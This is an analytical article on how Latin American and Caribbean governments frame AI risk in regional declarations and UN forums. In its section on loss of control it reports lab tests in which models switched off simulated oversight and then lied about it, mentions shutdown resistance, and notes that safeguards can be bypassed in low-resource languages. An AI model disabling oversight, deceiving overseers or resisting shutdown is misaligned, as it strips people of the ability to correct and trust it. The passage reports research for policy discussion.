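# Development, inclusion and safety in Latin American AI diplomacy

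## Two framings of AI risk and the bodies that discuss it

Latin American AI diplomacy is the effort of governments in Latin America and the Caribbean to agree among themselves, and negotiate with the rest of the world, on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Two declarations from late 2023 frame AI risk differently. On 23 and 24 October, ministers and senior officials from the region met in Santiago, Chile, for the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe. Their *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) warned that AI, without proper safeguards, can reinforce discrimination, exclusion and gender bias and deepen inequality within and between countries. Eight days later, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023),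 published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Chile and Brazil were among the countries represented at Bletchley Park.

The Santiago warning belongs to a development and inclusion framing, which treats AI governance first as a question of access, capacity, inequality, rights and fair benefit. Gisselle Burbano heads work on AI ethics for Latin America at the Montevideo office of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), an article on the news site SciDev.Net, she calls the region one of the most unequal in the world and adds that "AI can both deepen and reduce those gaps depending on how it is governed". Globethics (2026), an ethics network, published a regional position paper in July that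 measures the value of technology by its contribution to equity. The gap in access is large. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Latin America, Africa and Asia. In the report, more than 100 experts survey the evidence under a mandate from the Bletchley summit.

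The Bletchley warning reflects a safety framing, in which the first aim of AI governance is to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI systems. People who take this view ask what a model can do, who has tested it, and what would happen if a criminal misused it or its operators could no longer stop it.

The framings differ in their priorities, but many harms, including some that safety researchers study, fall under both. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in its training data. An engineer would call that a robustness failure, but it may also leave speakers of Quechua or Guaraní with weaker protection than speakers of English. A cyberattack on a public health service or benefits office is a security failure, and it most hurts people who cannot pay for a private alternative.

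Two complaints from the inclusion side are also about safety. The first is bias. A model that misjudges the symptoms of Indigenous patients discriminates against them, and the same malfunction can kill. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues accordingly discuss bias together with unreliable output in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The second complaint is dependence on a handful of foreign suppliers. Drawing on the 2025 edition of the safety report, Ebner and colleagues point out that if hospitals and banks all rely on the same few AI systems, one disruption can spread through whole sectors.

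Researchers also move the boundary between the two framings. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these topics out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability.

### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and loss of control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, translating and answering medical questions. A model stops being a frontier model when developers release more capable ones, but it keeps all its capabilities, including any dangerous ones.

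Ebner and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" to mean the possibility of severe, irreversible or globally disruptive harm, for example through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. They also count large-scale disinformation and socioeconomic disruption among the possible causes, so their category is broader than the one the Bletchley signatories had in mind. They find two schools in the literature. Much policy writing treats AI as amplifying existing social and political problems, while academic authors more often see the danger in the technology itself. Ebner and colleagues themselves think catastrophes would most likely arise when technical failures occur where institutions are fragile. On that view, a country's exposure to catastrophic risk depends partly on its administrative capacity, whether or not anyone there builds frontier models.

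Loss of control is the least familiar of the dangers. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They describe three conditions that would allow this:

1. The system has sufficient capabilities, such as deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers.
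2. It has a propensity to use them against human control, either because a person instructs it to or because its training left it with goals that its developers did not intend (researchers call this misalignment).
3. People deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access it needs to do harm.

They set apart a "passive" form, in which societies lose control by handing too many decisions to AI of their own accord.

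The evidence in their report, from February 2026, was mixed. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. But systems at the time lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication. Some experts thought human extinction plausible, while others thought catastrophe implausible, either because AI would never acquire the necessary capabilities or because monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Six months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with a nearly identical definition, took a more urgent tone. It judges, from "some early signs", that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. Most of its evidence still concerns precursors, such as resistance to shutdown,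 and not the scenario itself.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

Suppose a public hospital in Asunción offers patients a chatbot that asks about their symptoms and tells them how urgently they need to come in. A developer abroad trained the underlying model. A local software firm added a chat window, medical instructions and a link to the appointment book, which turned the model into what Bengio and colleagues call a system. The hospital then began using it.

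A deployment-level rule is a duty tied to a use of AI. In this case it binds the hospital and can also bind the software firm. They might have to tell patients that the chatbot is a machine, have a nurse review urgent cases, keep health records confidential, and check that the chatbot serves Guaraní speakers as well as it serves Spanish speakers. These duties stay the same if the firm changes the model, and they end if the hospital stops using the chatbot.

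A model-level rule places a duty on a model's developer because of what the model can do. Here the developer is the company abroad. It might have to test, before release, whether the model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, report the results to a public authority, and guard the model against theft. These duties fall on the company rather than the hospital, and they apply even if no hospital ever uses the model.

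Each kind of rule leaves a gap. The hospital cannot test for hidden flaws in a model whose workings are a trade secret, and Bengio and colleagues list this lack of information among the main obstacles for policymakers. The developer does not know whether a nurse is on shift in Asunción. Paraguay's legislature can bind a Paraguayan hospital directly, but it can bind a foreign developer only through conditions on market access or an agreement with other states.

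Legislators who want a model-level rule must decide which models it covers. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so some have used a stand-in, the compute threshold: an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The best-known figure is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. If the training of a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. (Bengio and colleagues warn that "systemic risk" has a special sense in the Act, where it refers to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. In their own report it means harm that comes from changes in society.)

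A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so the duties apply.

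A threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate where its model will fall before training begins, and a university training a modest model falls far below it. But computation is only loosely tied to danger. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer when it answers. A count of training operations does not include that last computation. To allow for some error in both directions, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold and lets a developer above it argue that its model poses no such risk.

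### One word for safety and security

English speakers in this field distinguish safety from security. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system *safe* if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and *secure* if it can withstand technical interference such as a cyberattack. Spanish uses "seguridad" for both, and Portuguese uses "segurança". The same nouns also cover policing ("seguridad pública", "segurança pública") and national security.

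In the Santiago text, for example, the ministers' principles include "seguridad y protección", a pair from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics that corresponds to "safety and security" in the English version. A few lines later the ministers list "seguridad de la información", or information security. "Seguridad" means safety in the first phrase and security in the second. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. English readers could take the change as a shift in priorities, but both names translate naturally into Spanish as "Instituto de Seguridad de la IA".

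The phrase "IA segura", common to both languages, is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The headline of the United Nations press release *La ONU inaugura el Diálogo Global con un llamamiento urgente* (2026) includes a call for "una IA segura e inclusiva". A reader might take this to mean models that will not help to build weapons, systems that hackers cannot break into, or apps that do not expose children's data. The frequency of "seguridad" in a declaration is thus a poor measure of its signatories' interest in frontier risk.

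### Where governments discuss AI

Three of the relevant forums are groupings of Latin American or developing countries. UNESCO and the development bank CAF support the regional ministerial summits on AI ethics, which have met in Santiago (2023), Montevideo (2024) and Santo Domingo (2026). The summits are to be held every year from now on, according to the OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The region's governments have sought common political positions through CELAC, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, since 2011, and Uruguay holds its presidency until the end of 2026, according to Sputnik's *Consenso latinoamericano sobre Naciones Unidas puede revitalizar a la CELAC, dice experto* (2026). The Group of 77, which now has more than 130 members, is the bloc of developing countries that negotiates jointly at the United Nations, often with China.

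Two others grew out of concern about frontier models. The AI safety summits began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and India (2026), with "safety" dropping out of the title along the way. The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Their remits differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that South Korea's institute covers loss of control, while its US counterpart concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

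The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in 2025, and both began work in 2026. The UN Scientific Panel has 40 independent experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to report every year on the state of the evidence. The Global Dialogue is a UN meeting on AI governance for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July (United Nations, 2026). Its agenda included both framings. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026) lists four themes, including "bridging AI divides" and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, but the two are separate.

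### Four positions

In these forums, people who speak for or about Latin America take four main positions, and some hold more than one. Those who put development first want access, skills, infrastructure and protection for vulnerable groups. Those who want to engage with frontier risk reply that a dangerous model can harm a country that didn't build it, so such countries should help test these models and write the rules for them.

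A third position is sovereignty. In ABC Color's *América Latina y el Caribe buscan estrechar la colaboración* (2026), Marco Llinás, a division director at the UN's economic commission for the region (ECLAC, or Cepal in Spanish), explained that countries should gain more power to decide for themselves, buy technology on an informed basis and avoid dependence on AI suppliers. On 2 December 2026, delegates of 24 states approved a digital agenda that makes digital sovereignty a regional priority, as La Estrella de Panamá reported in *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital*. The fourth position is light regulation. Its supporters fear that binding rules would drive away investment and slow the spread of AI. They often share the sovereignty camp's distrust of rules from abroad, but want the state to do much less at home.

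## What the regional declarations say about risk

Between October 2023 and June 2026, Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted seven joint texts that deal wholly or partly with AI. Ministers and senior officials working on AI agreed four of them, in Santiago, Cartagena, Montevideo and Santo Domingo. ECLAC brought governments together for a fifth, on digital policy. Heads of state and government agreed the other two through CELAC, one jointly with the European Union. All seven are political declarations and create no legal duties.

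The declarations' names are easy to confuse. ECLAC's text of November 2024 is also called the Santiago Declaration. The ministers in Santiago cite an older "Declaración de Montevideo" from March 2023 in their footnotes. In October 2026, a meeting on digital government adopted a second Santo Domingo declaration.

### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

The ministers who met in Santiago in October 2023 wrote more about risk than their successors in Cartagena or Montevideo. In the *Declaración de Santiago* they refer to AI's "potenciales amenazas" (potential threats) and to risks for human rights, and they raise concerns about work, privacy, democracy, state affairs and new inequalities. They attribute these risks to "determinadas aplicaciones de la IA" (certain applications of AI), which suggests regulating particular uses. But they also want human rights considered throughout AI's life cycle,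 and they ask for due diligence from those who design, develop and use it. On regulation, they agreed only to begin analysing whether the region needs new legal frameworks and to balance *ex ante* regulation (before harm occurs) against support for innovation. The document refers to "the countries signing here" without listing them.

The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), which came out of a meeting on 8 and 9 August, lists seventeen countries at its head: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Uruguay. Their ministers wanted to influence the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation due that September. They grouped their commitments under AI "ecosystems", education and governance. They hoped to avoid bias and discrimination, and asked that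 any international framework pay particular attention to gaps in access, talent, data, infrastructure and regulatory capacity. The word "riesgo" (risk) does not appear in paragraphs 1 to 5.14.

Cuba made the only reservation at Cartagena, which concerned international organisations rather than the dangers of AI. It objected to paragraph 4, which acknowledges the support of several such organisations, because some of them do not represent every country in the region. It presumably meant the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank, in which it does not take part.

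Ministers met again in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. The *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) has no list of countries, but the OECD names 15. Compared with Cartagena's list, the OECD's adds Mexico, Jamaica and El Salvador and omits Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Guyana and Suriname. It may be incomplete, since Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) reported 20 countries present. The ministers approved a regional roadmap and mentioned risk twice. They called for cooperation to mitigate the risks of developing and using AI, "particularly in the enjoyment of human rights", and they wanted governance to take account of "current and potential risks" in light of the region's own circumstances.

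ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024) followed on 8 November, issued on behalf of "the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean", again without listing them. It covers the whole of digital policy, from rural internet access to electronic signatures. Government representatives supported "ethical and responsible frameworks" for AI that remain flexible as the technology changes. The passage on "digital threats" and the resilience of systems is about digital security in general and does not mention AI. The declaration came with a two-year digital agenda, eLAC2026, which more than 350 delegates and leaders approved, according to Panamá América's *Aprueban Agenda Digital latinoamericana para 'desarrollar y aprovechar' la IA* (2024).

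On 9 November 2025, leaders of CELAC and the European Union met in Santa Marta, Colombia. Only one of the 52 paragraphs in their joint declaration (CELAC-UE, 2025), paragraph 42, concerns AI. In it, the leaders promise to promote AI that is "segura, protegida y fiable" (safe, secure and trustworthy) and its ethical governance. The paragraph also includes due diligence, impact assessment over the technology's whole life cycle, and each state's sovereign right to decide its own technology policy. Argentina dissociated itself from this paragraph and from paragraph 44, which is about disinformation and hate speech. Paraguay also dissociated itself from paragraph 44, and Venezuela withdrew from the whole declaration.

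CELAC's own leaders met in Bogotá on 21 March 2026, and their *Declaración de Bogotá* (2026) again has a single paragraph on AI. It starts from the potential of emerging technologies, including AI, to drive development and narrow the digital divide. It then calls for a multilateral framework and for international approaches that are "compatibles, responsables, éticos y seguros". Nicaragua did not adopt the declaration. No other government dissociated itself from the AI paragraph, including Argentina, which had rejected the one in Santa Marta four months earlier. Both paragraphs use the words "ethical" and "safe", so Argentina is unlikely to have objected to those. The Bogotá text does not mention due diligence or impact assessment, and it adds "technological neutrality" and a role for private companies. Argentina gave no reasons in either text, so any explanation is a guess.

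The OECD's summary of the declaration from the third ministerial summit on AI ethics lists AI-driven disinformation, equitable access to technology and the environmental impact of AI as the specific challenges. The summit met in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. More than 20 countries took part, according to Diario Libre's *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (2026). Cuba sent a deputy minister of communications, according to CNC TV Granma's *Participa Cuba en Cumbre Ministerial sobre Ética de la IA*. EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* lists delegations from Barbados, Jamaica, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Anguilla, Aruba and Curaçao. The last three are not sovereign states, so such totals use "countries" loosely.

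### A count of the words

The table counts words in the Spanish versions, except for ECLAC's declaration, where it uses the English translation. For the two CELAC texts, it covers only the paragraphs on digital technology. The counts include titles but not footnotes.

| Text | Part counted | Ethics | Inclusion or gaps | Human rights | Sovereignty | Safety or security | Risk | Frontier, catastrophic or loss-of-control risk |
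|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | Whole text | 16 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | Paragraphs 1 to 5.14 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | Whole text | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ECLAC, November 2024 | Whole text (English) | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| CELAC-UE, November 2025 | Paragraphs 42 to 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
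| CELAC, March 2026 | Paragraph 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Ethics" covers every form of the word. "Inclusion or gaps" covers "inclusión", "inclusivo", "incluyente" and "brecha", and "safety or security" covers "seguridad" and "seguro" but not "asegurar" (to ensure). The last column covers "frontera", "catastrófico", "existencial" and "pérdida de control", or their English equivalents. The table omits Santo Domingo because its summary is in the OECD's words, not the ministers'.

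The zeros in the last column are the firmest result, but the small numbers under "risk" are more surprising. In four of the six texts, governments discuss AI without using the word "risk" in the part counted.

The other columns need more caution. "Ethics" leads partly because it appears in names. Seven of the ten mentions in the Montevideo text are in the title of a summit, a working group or UNESCO's recommendation. The count also misses synonyms. The ministers in Santiago wanted coordinated positions with a view to "autonomía e independencia" in decisions about AI, which is close to what others call digital sovereignty, but the table gives them a zero for it. The count doesn't separate the senses of "seguridad" either. One of Santiago's five mentions is about the secure exchange of data, and ECLAC's are mostly about digital security in general. Word counts also can't show how much money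 or staff a government commits to something it mentions, or what its delegates would accept if another country proposed it.

### Phrases that could stretch to frontier risk

The English *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) says that regional and global governance matters because AI has an impact on all areas, "including" "ethics, safety and equity". Safety is listed here as an area that AI affects, not as a goal. The Spanish text uses "seguridad", which can mean either safety or security. The same sentence opens with each country's power to set its own policies, and it can hardly be read as a commitment on dangerous models.

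Read generously, the phrase "current and potential risks" leaves more room for a model-level rule. A potential risk is one that has not yet caused harm, so the phrase could cover loss of control. The ministers also refer to "all stages" of the AI life cycle, which would include training, before anyone uses a model. But the rest of the sentence is about the region's social and economic circumstances, digital inclusion and fair access, and the ministers give no example of a potential risk.

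The Cartagena declaration uses "segura" or "seguro" five times, always in a string of adjectives such as "ética, segura, inclusiva, eficiente y dinámica". Deleting the word would not change any commitment. The ministers spelled out what inclusion requires, with promises on digital gaps, access and literacy, but they did not do the same for safety.

Paragraph 5.5 of the same declaration comes closest to the vocabulary of frontier AI. The signatories commit to sharing good practice on building "modelos de propósito general y avanzados" (general-purpose and advanced models) in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that reflect the region's cultures and languages. The ministers treat advanced models as something the region lacks and ought to have, and the paragraph does not mention testing them. If the plan succeeded on a large enough scale, some of these governments would have a developer of such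 models in their jurisdiction, and rules for the models themselves would become a domestic question.

Two passages in the Santiago declaration deserve more attention than they usually get. The ministers twice list the principle of "supervisión y decisión humana" (human oversight and decision), which they took from UNESCO's recommendation. In a welfare office, this principle means that a person reviews the machine's decisions, but it would also rule out loss of control of a highly autonomous system. The ministers do not say which use they had in mind. In paragraph 10, they observe that many scenarios are still "impensados" (not yet thought of) and call it an unavoidable duty to anticipate them with the best available evidence and in dialogue with scientists. A government that wanted the region to study catastrophic risk could cite this paragraph as its mandate.

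The phrase "segura, protegida y fiable" in the Santa Marta declaration is the most likely to carry the technical sense. It uses separate words for "safe" and "secure", and it closely matches the "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" on the agenda of the UN's Global Dialogue. Because the European Union is a party to the declaration, the wording is weaker evidence of what Latin American governments would write among themselves. Four months later in Bogotá, CELAC's leaders kept only "seguros" of the three terms.

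### The roadmap and the late summit

The ministers set out their practical programme in two roadmaps, approved at Montevideo (for 2024–2025) and Santo Domingo (for 2026–2027), which cover the same five areas. The first, governance and regulation, covers laws and oversight, and Gisselle Burbano of UNESCO expects the new roadmap to give governments tools for designing and evaluating them. The second, talent and the future of work, covers skills and jobs. EIN Presswire's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap*, a UNESCO release, mentions training for public officials, teachers, court staff and journalists, among others. The third is the protection of vulnerable groups. In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, Burbano names women, Afro-Caribbean and Indigenous communities, informal workers and children as particularly exposed to biased algorithms, job losses and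 environmental damage. The fourth, environment, sustainability and climate change, covers both the use of AI for climate action and the technology's own footprint. The fifth, infrastructure, covers the technical base, such as data standards. The ministers in Santiago had already suggested that countries share computing capacity.

Frontier risk could be addressed under governance and regulation, through a duty to test models before release, or under infrastructure, through a shared testing laboratory. The OECD's list of planned outputs includes neither measure. It includes a course on gender in AI, a regional standard for data infrastructure, studies and workshops on infrastructure and data "sandboxes" (controlled test settings), and two items on disinformation.

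The disinformation items set out specific measures. A regional group of technical specialists, academics and people from international organisations will monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response. A "playbook" will set out how to react quickly to an incident. Burbano justifies these measures by pointing to the region's frequent elections and heavy use of social networks. Luciana Benotti, who works on language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that no mathematical method can separate true from false information in the output of generative models. If she is right, the group will have to rely more on monitoring and fast correction than on automatic filters.

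This is the closest the regional process has come to preparing for an AI emergency. Ebner and colleagues count large-scale disinformation among the possible causes of catastrophe. But the group's remit is false content, and expertise in tracing a fabricated video does not help much in judging whether a model can assist an attack on a power grid. The subject is also politically delicate, as Argentina and Paraguay had shown at Santa Marta.

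The roadmap also depends on meetings that have not been held on schedule. At Montevideo in October 2024, the ministers agreed to hold their summit every year. In mid-September 2025, Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) gave the dates of the next summit as 2 and 3 October. The summit took place in June 2026, more than 20 months after Montevideo, and the region had begun that year with a roadmap that covered only 2024 and 2025. At Santo Domingo, the ministers again promised annual summits.

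The regional working group on AI ethics does the work between summits. Chile led it first, then Uruguay, and the Dominican Republic has the chair for 2026–2027, as DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported. In Santiago, the ministers intended the group as a step towards a regional intergovernmental council on AI. The Montevideo text does not mention the council, and in Santo Domingo the ministers made the working group itself permanent. The group may update the roadmap's outputs periodically, so a new subject might not have to wait for the next summit.

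### Sovereignty at Santo Domingo and after

In Montevideo the ministers described the roadmap as an instrument to strengthen "la soberanía digital de nuestra región" (the digital sovereignty of our region). Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Republic in Uruguay who did not attend the Santo Domingo summit, told SciDev.Net that the new agreement does not contain the word "sovereignty", which he takes to mean using knowledge produced by and for the region. The word is also absent from the OECD's summary, which is consistent with his remark but does not confirm it. A summary can omit a word that appears once in a preamble, and the Montevideo ministers used the word in theirs.

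Even if Lecumberry is right, the omission of "sovereignty" would be a weak sign of retreat. The ministers in Santiago and Cartagena had not used the word either, and the roadmap that was supposed to strengthen digital sovereignty keeps the same five areas. CELAC's leaders also left it out of their AI paragraph at Bogotá, although they used "soberanía" in the paragraphs on energy and space.

On 1 and 2 October 2026, officials from more than 20 countries met in Santo Domingo to discuss digital government and adopted a ministerial declaration. It deals mainly with digital identity, public digital infrastructure and making government systems work together. Edgar Batista, head of the host country's digital agency, said that delegates were leaving with commitments to protect "nuestra soberanía digital", according to Al Momento's *Más de 20 países aprueban Declaración Ministerial de SD*.

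On 3 November, ministers from the Ibero-American countries, a group that includes Spain and Portugal, launched an Alliance for Artificial Intelligence and agreed a Declaration of Madrid. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) lists the alliance's aims as AI that is "responsable, segura y centrada en las personas" (responsible, safe and centred on people) and stronger digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves. A month later, delegates of 24 states made digital sovereignty a regional priority in their digital agenda.

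### Whether silence means rejection

The declarations provide no evidence that the region opposes dealing with frontier risk. Governments in these forums have a recognised way of refusing language, which Cuba used over a list of organisations, Argentina over a whole paragraph on AI and Paraguay over disinformation. None of them has used it against a passage on catastrophic risk, because none of the six texts in the table contains one.

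Chile's conduct is also evidence against reading silence about catastrophic harm as rejection. It hosted the Santiago summit, whose declaration leaves out such harm, and eight days later was represented at Bletchley Park, where the declaration names it. Chile also led the regional working group for the following year. The four ministerial meetings on AI also had a limited subject. Three were summits on the ethics of AI, and the ministers' main reference was UNESCO's recommendation on that subject. A civil-society position paper published by Globethics likewise treats the three summits as a roadmap based on ethics.

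Subjects on the roadmap get planned outputs, a working group to follow them and a place on the agenda of the next summit. Frontier risk is not on the roadmap, so it gets none of these. A Latin American delegate who wanted the Global Dialogue to discuss testing advanced models would have to argue from general phrases about *ex ante* regulation or the AI life cycle. A delegate who wanted to block the idea would also have little to cite beyond each country's right to set its own policies.

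## The case for development and inclusion first

Uruguay, which chairs the Group of 77 in 2026, spoke for the bloc and China at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The delegation argued that AI can improve hospitals, schools, farms and public offices, but only where a country has the infrastructure, money, skills and policy space to use it. It also expects the divide between countries to depend less on access to the technology and more on the capacity to develop it, govern it and adapt it to local needs.

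### What the Group of 77 wants

The Group made four requests in Geneva. It asked for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, research centres and regulators instead of isolated training courses. It asked for voluntary financing to pay for this. It also asked for the Global Dialogue to connect governments with partners and technical help, so that policy talks lead to projects. The fourth request was for the UN to coordinate its work on AI, so that the Scientific Panel would supply evidence, member states would give political direction, and UN agencies would use both to provide practical support.

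Funding is the least certain part. In April, when diplomats were still planning the meeting, G77 negotiators pointed out that the co-chairs' outline did not mention the proposed Global Fund on AI. In late September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still telling the Group's foreign ministers that their support for establishing a fund was important, according to WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026). Government contributions would also be voluntary.

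Safety comes near the end of the Geneva statement. The Group recognises the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and calls transparency and human oversight essential, then adds that countries need "concrete support" to put these principles into practice. It does not mention frontier models, catastrophic risk or loss of control. It cites the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published days earlier, as confirmation that computing power and expertise are highly concentrated, but omits the panel's warning in the same report that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

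In New York on 8 May, G77 diplomats had called voluntary approaches alone "insufficient to address systemic risks", though the examples they gave were discrimination, bias and exclusion. Five days later, in a session on safe AI and human rights, G77 diplomats asked for stronger accountability for technology companies but opposed standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". The Group therefore does not object to binding duties as such, but worries about who would have to comply with them and who would pay.

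These texts are only partial evidence of Latin American opinion, because they are compromises among the Group's more than 130 member states, which do not include Mexico. The Group also speaks jointly with China, whose companies, along with American ones, develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. On 8 May the Group's diplomats said that the countries and corporations controlling AI were "mainly from the North".

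### The civil-society position paper

Civil society and academia prepared their own, more detailed position for the Geneva meeting. Globethics coordinated it through a regional survey, an online meeting on 19 June and a side event at the ministerial summit in Santo Domingo on 24 June. More than 20 organisations attended the online meeting, according to Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Thirty organisations and academic institutions from ten countries contributed, as did some with a wider reach, and 18 organisations endorsed the final text. Four of the 18 are from Ecuador and three from the Dominican Republic, but none is from Uruguay, Peru or the English-speaking Caribbean. The consultation was also quick, as the online meeting took place only 17 days before the Dialogue opened.

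The paper's ten headline recommendations are, in short:

1. Direct international cooperation towards technological sovereignty, with regional computing infrastructure, independent audit capacity, measures to train and keep talent, and UNESCO's readiness assessment as a common diagnostic tool.
2. Put connectivity, changes in work and digital literacy at the centre of AI governance, and fund them.
3. Recognise linguistic and cultural diversity as a digital right, with a fund to build text collections in languages that have little digital data.
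4. Make the participation of civil society and academia a binding condition of governance processes.
5. Guarantee transparency, independent audits and human oversight throughout a system's life cycle.
6. Adopt binding international instruments and promote ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI.
7. Establish red lines.
8. Treat AI as an amplifier of violence against women and children, and require developers to design for safety.
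9. Count water, energy and carbon use when judging whether AI is trustworthy.
10. Support the creation of a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights.

The paper has seven red lines. The endorsing organisations want states to ban lethal autonomous weapons, mass biometric surveillance (including remote identification in public spaces), social scoring, and predictive policing based on profiling. They also want bans on using biometric data to sort people by race, beliefs or similar traits, and on emotion recognition in employment, education, migration and law enforcement. The last red line applies to systems that decide on credit, jobs, benefits, migration or justice only if they operate without meaningful human oversight, transparency or a way to appeal.

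All seven concern uses of AI, so none would stop a company from training a model that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. Several would restrain governments more than companies, since surveillance and predictive policing systems are bought mostly by police forces and ministries. Civil society and the Group of 77 both put development first, but they differ on how far to restrain governments. The Group wants member states at the core of decisions, with full respect for national sovereignty, while the organisations behind the paper want limits on what those states may do.

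The organisations say that the region directs its attention mainly to harms that have already occurred, "without neglecting the emerging risks of frontier models and agentic systems". Agentic systems plan and act with little human supervision. The organisations argue that effort should go to harms people already suffer, while governments remain able to anticipate dangerous new capabilities.

None of the ten headline recommendations mentions frontier models, but the detailed ones give the promise some substance. Globethics and its partners ask for accountability rules suited to frontier and agentic systems, and for a regional testing capacity that would cooperate with the international network of AI safety institutes. To promote inclusion, they also want to require frontier developers to report which languages their models cover and to help pay for digitising Indigenous and creole languages.

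### Data, access and documented harm

The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, also calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It goes further than the Group of 77 on economic matters. The Centre wants governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource, make technology transfer mandatory and promote open-source AI. It also asks that developing countries help set "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks".

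In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, Danish (2026) argues that large AI companies take data from developing countries, process it abroad and keep most of the value. Danish works at the South Centre but wrote in a personal capacity. Danish asks the Scientific Panel to calculate how much value leaves in this way and how access to frontier models is changing. Like the Cartagena declaration, the paper treats frontier models as a good that countries should share more fairly.

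Derechos Digitales, a Latin American organisation with 20 years of work on technology and human rights, begins its argument with harm. In March its director of public policy, Paloma Lara Castro, used her *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to ask for a Dialogue in which people from the Global South shape the agenda rather than attend for show. She also asked for it to act on repeated calls for moratoria and bans, for example on facial recognition at protests.

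In *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, two of her colleagues, Venturini and Meira (2026), describe four reasons AI companies escape responsibility. The companies may have no legal presence in the countries where their systems do harm. Rules differ, so a system can face strict scrutiny in one country and almost none in another. Some companies have more money and lawyers than the governments they negotiate with. No single source brings together evidence of harm along the supply chain.

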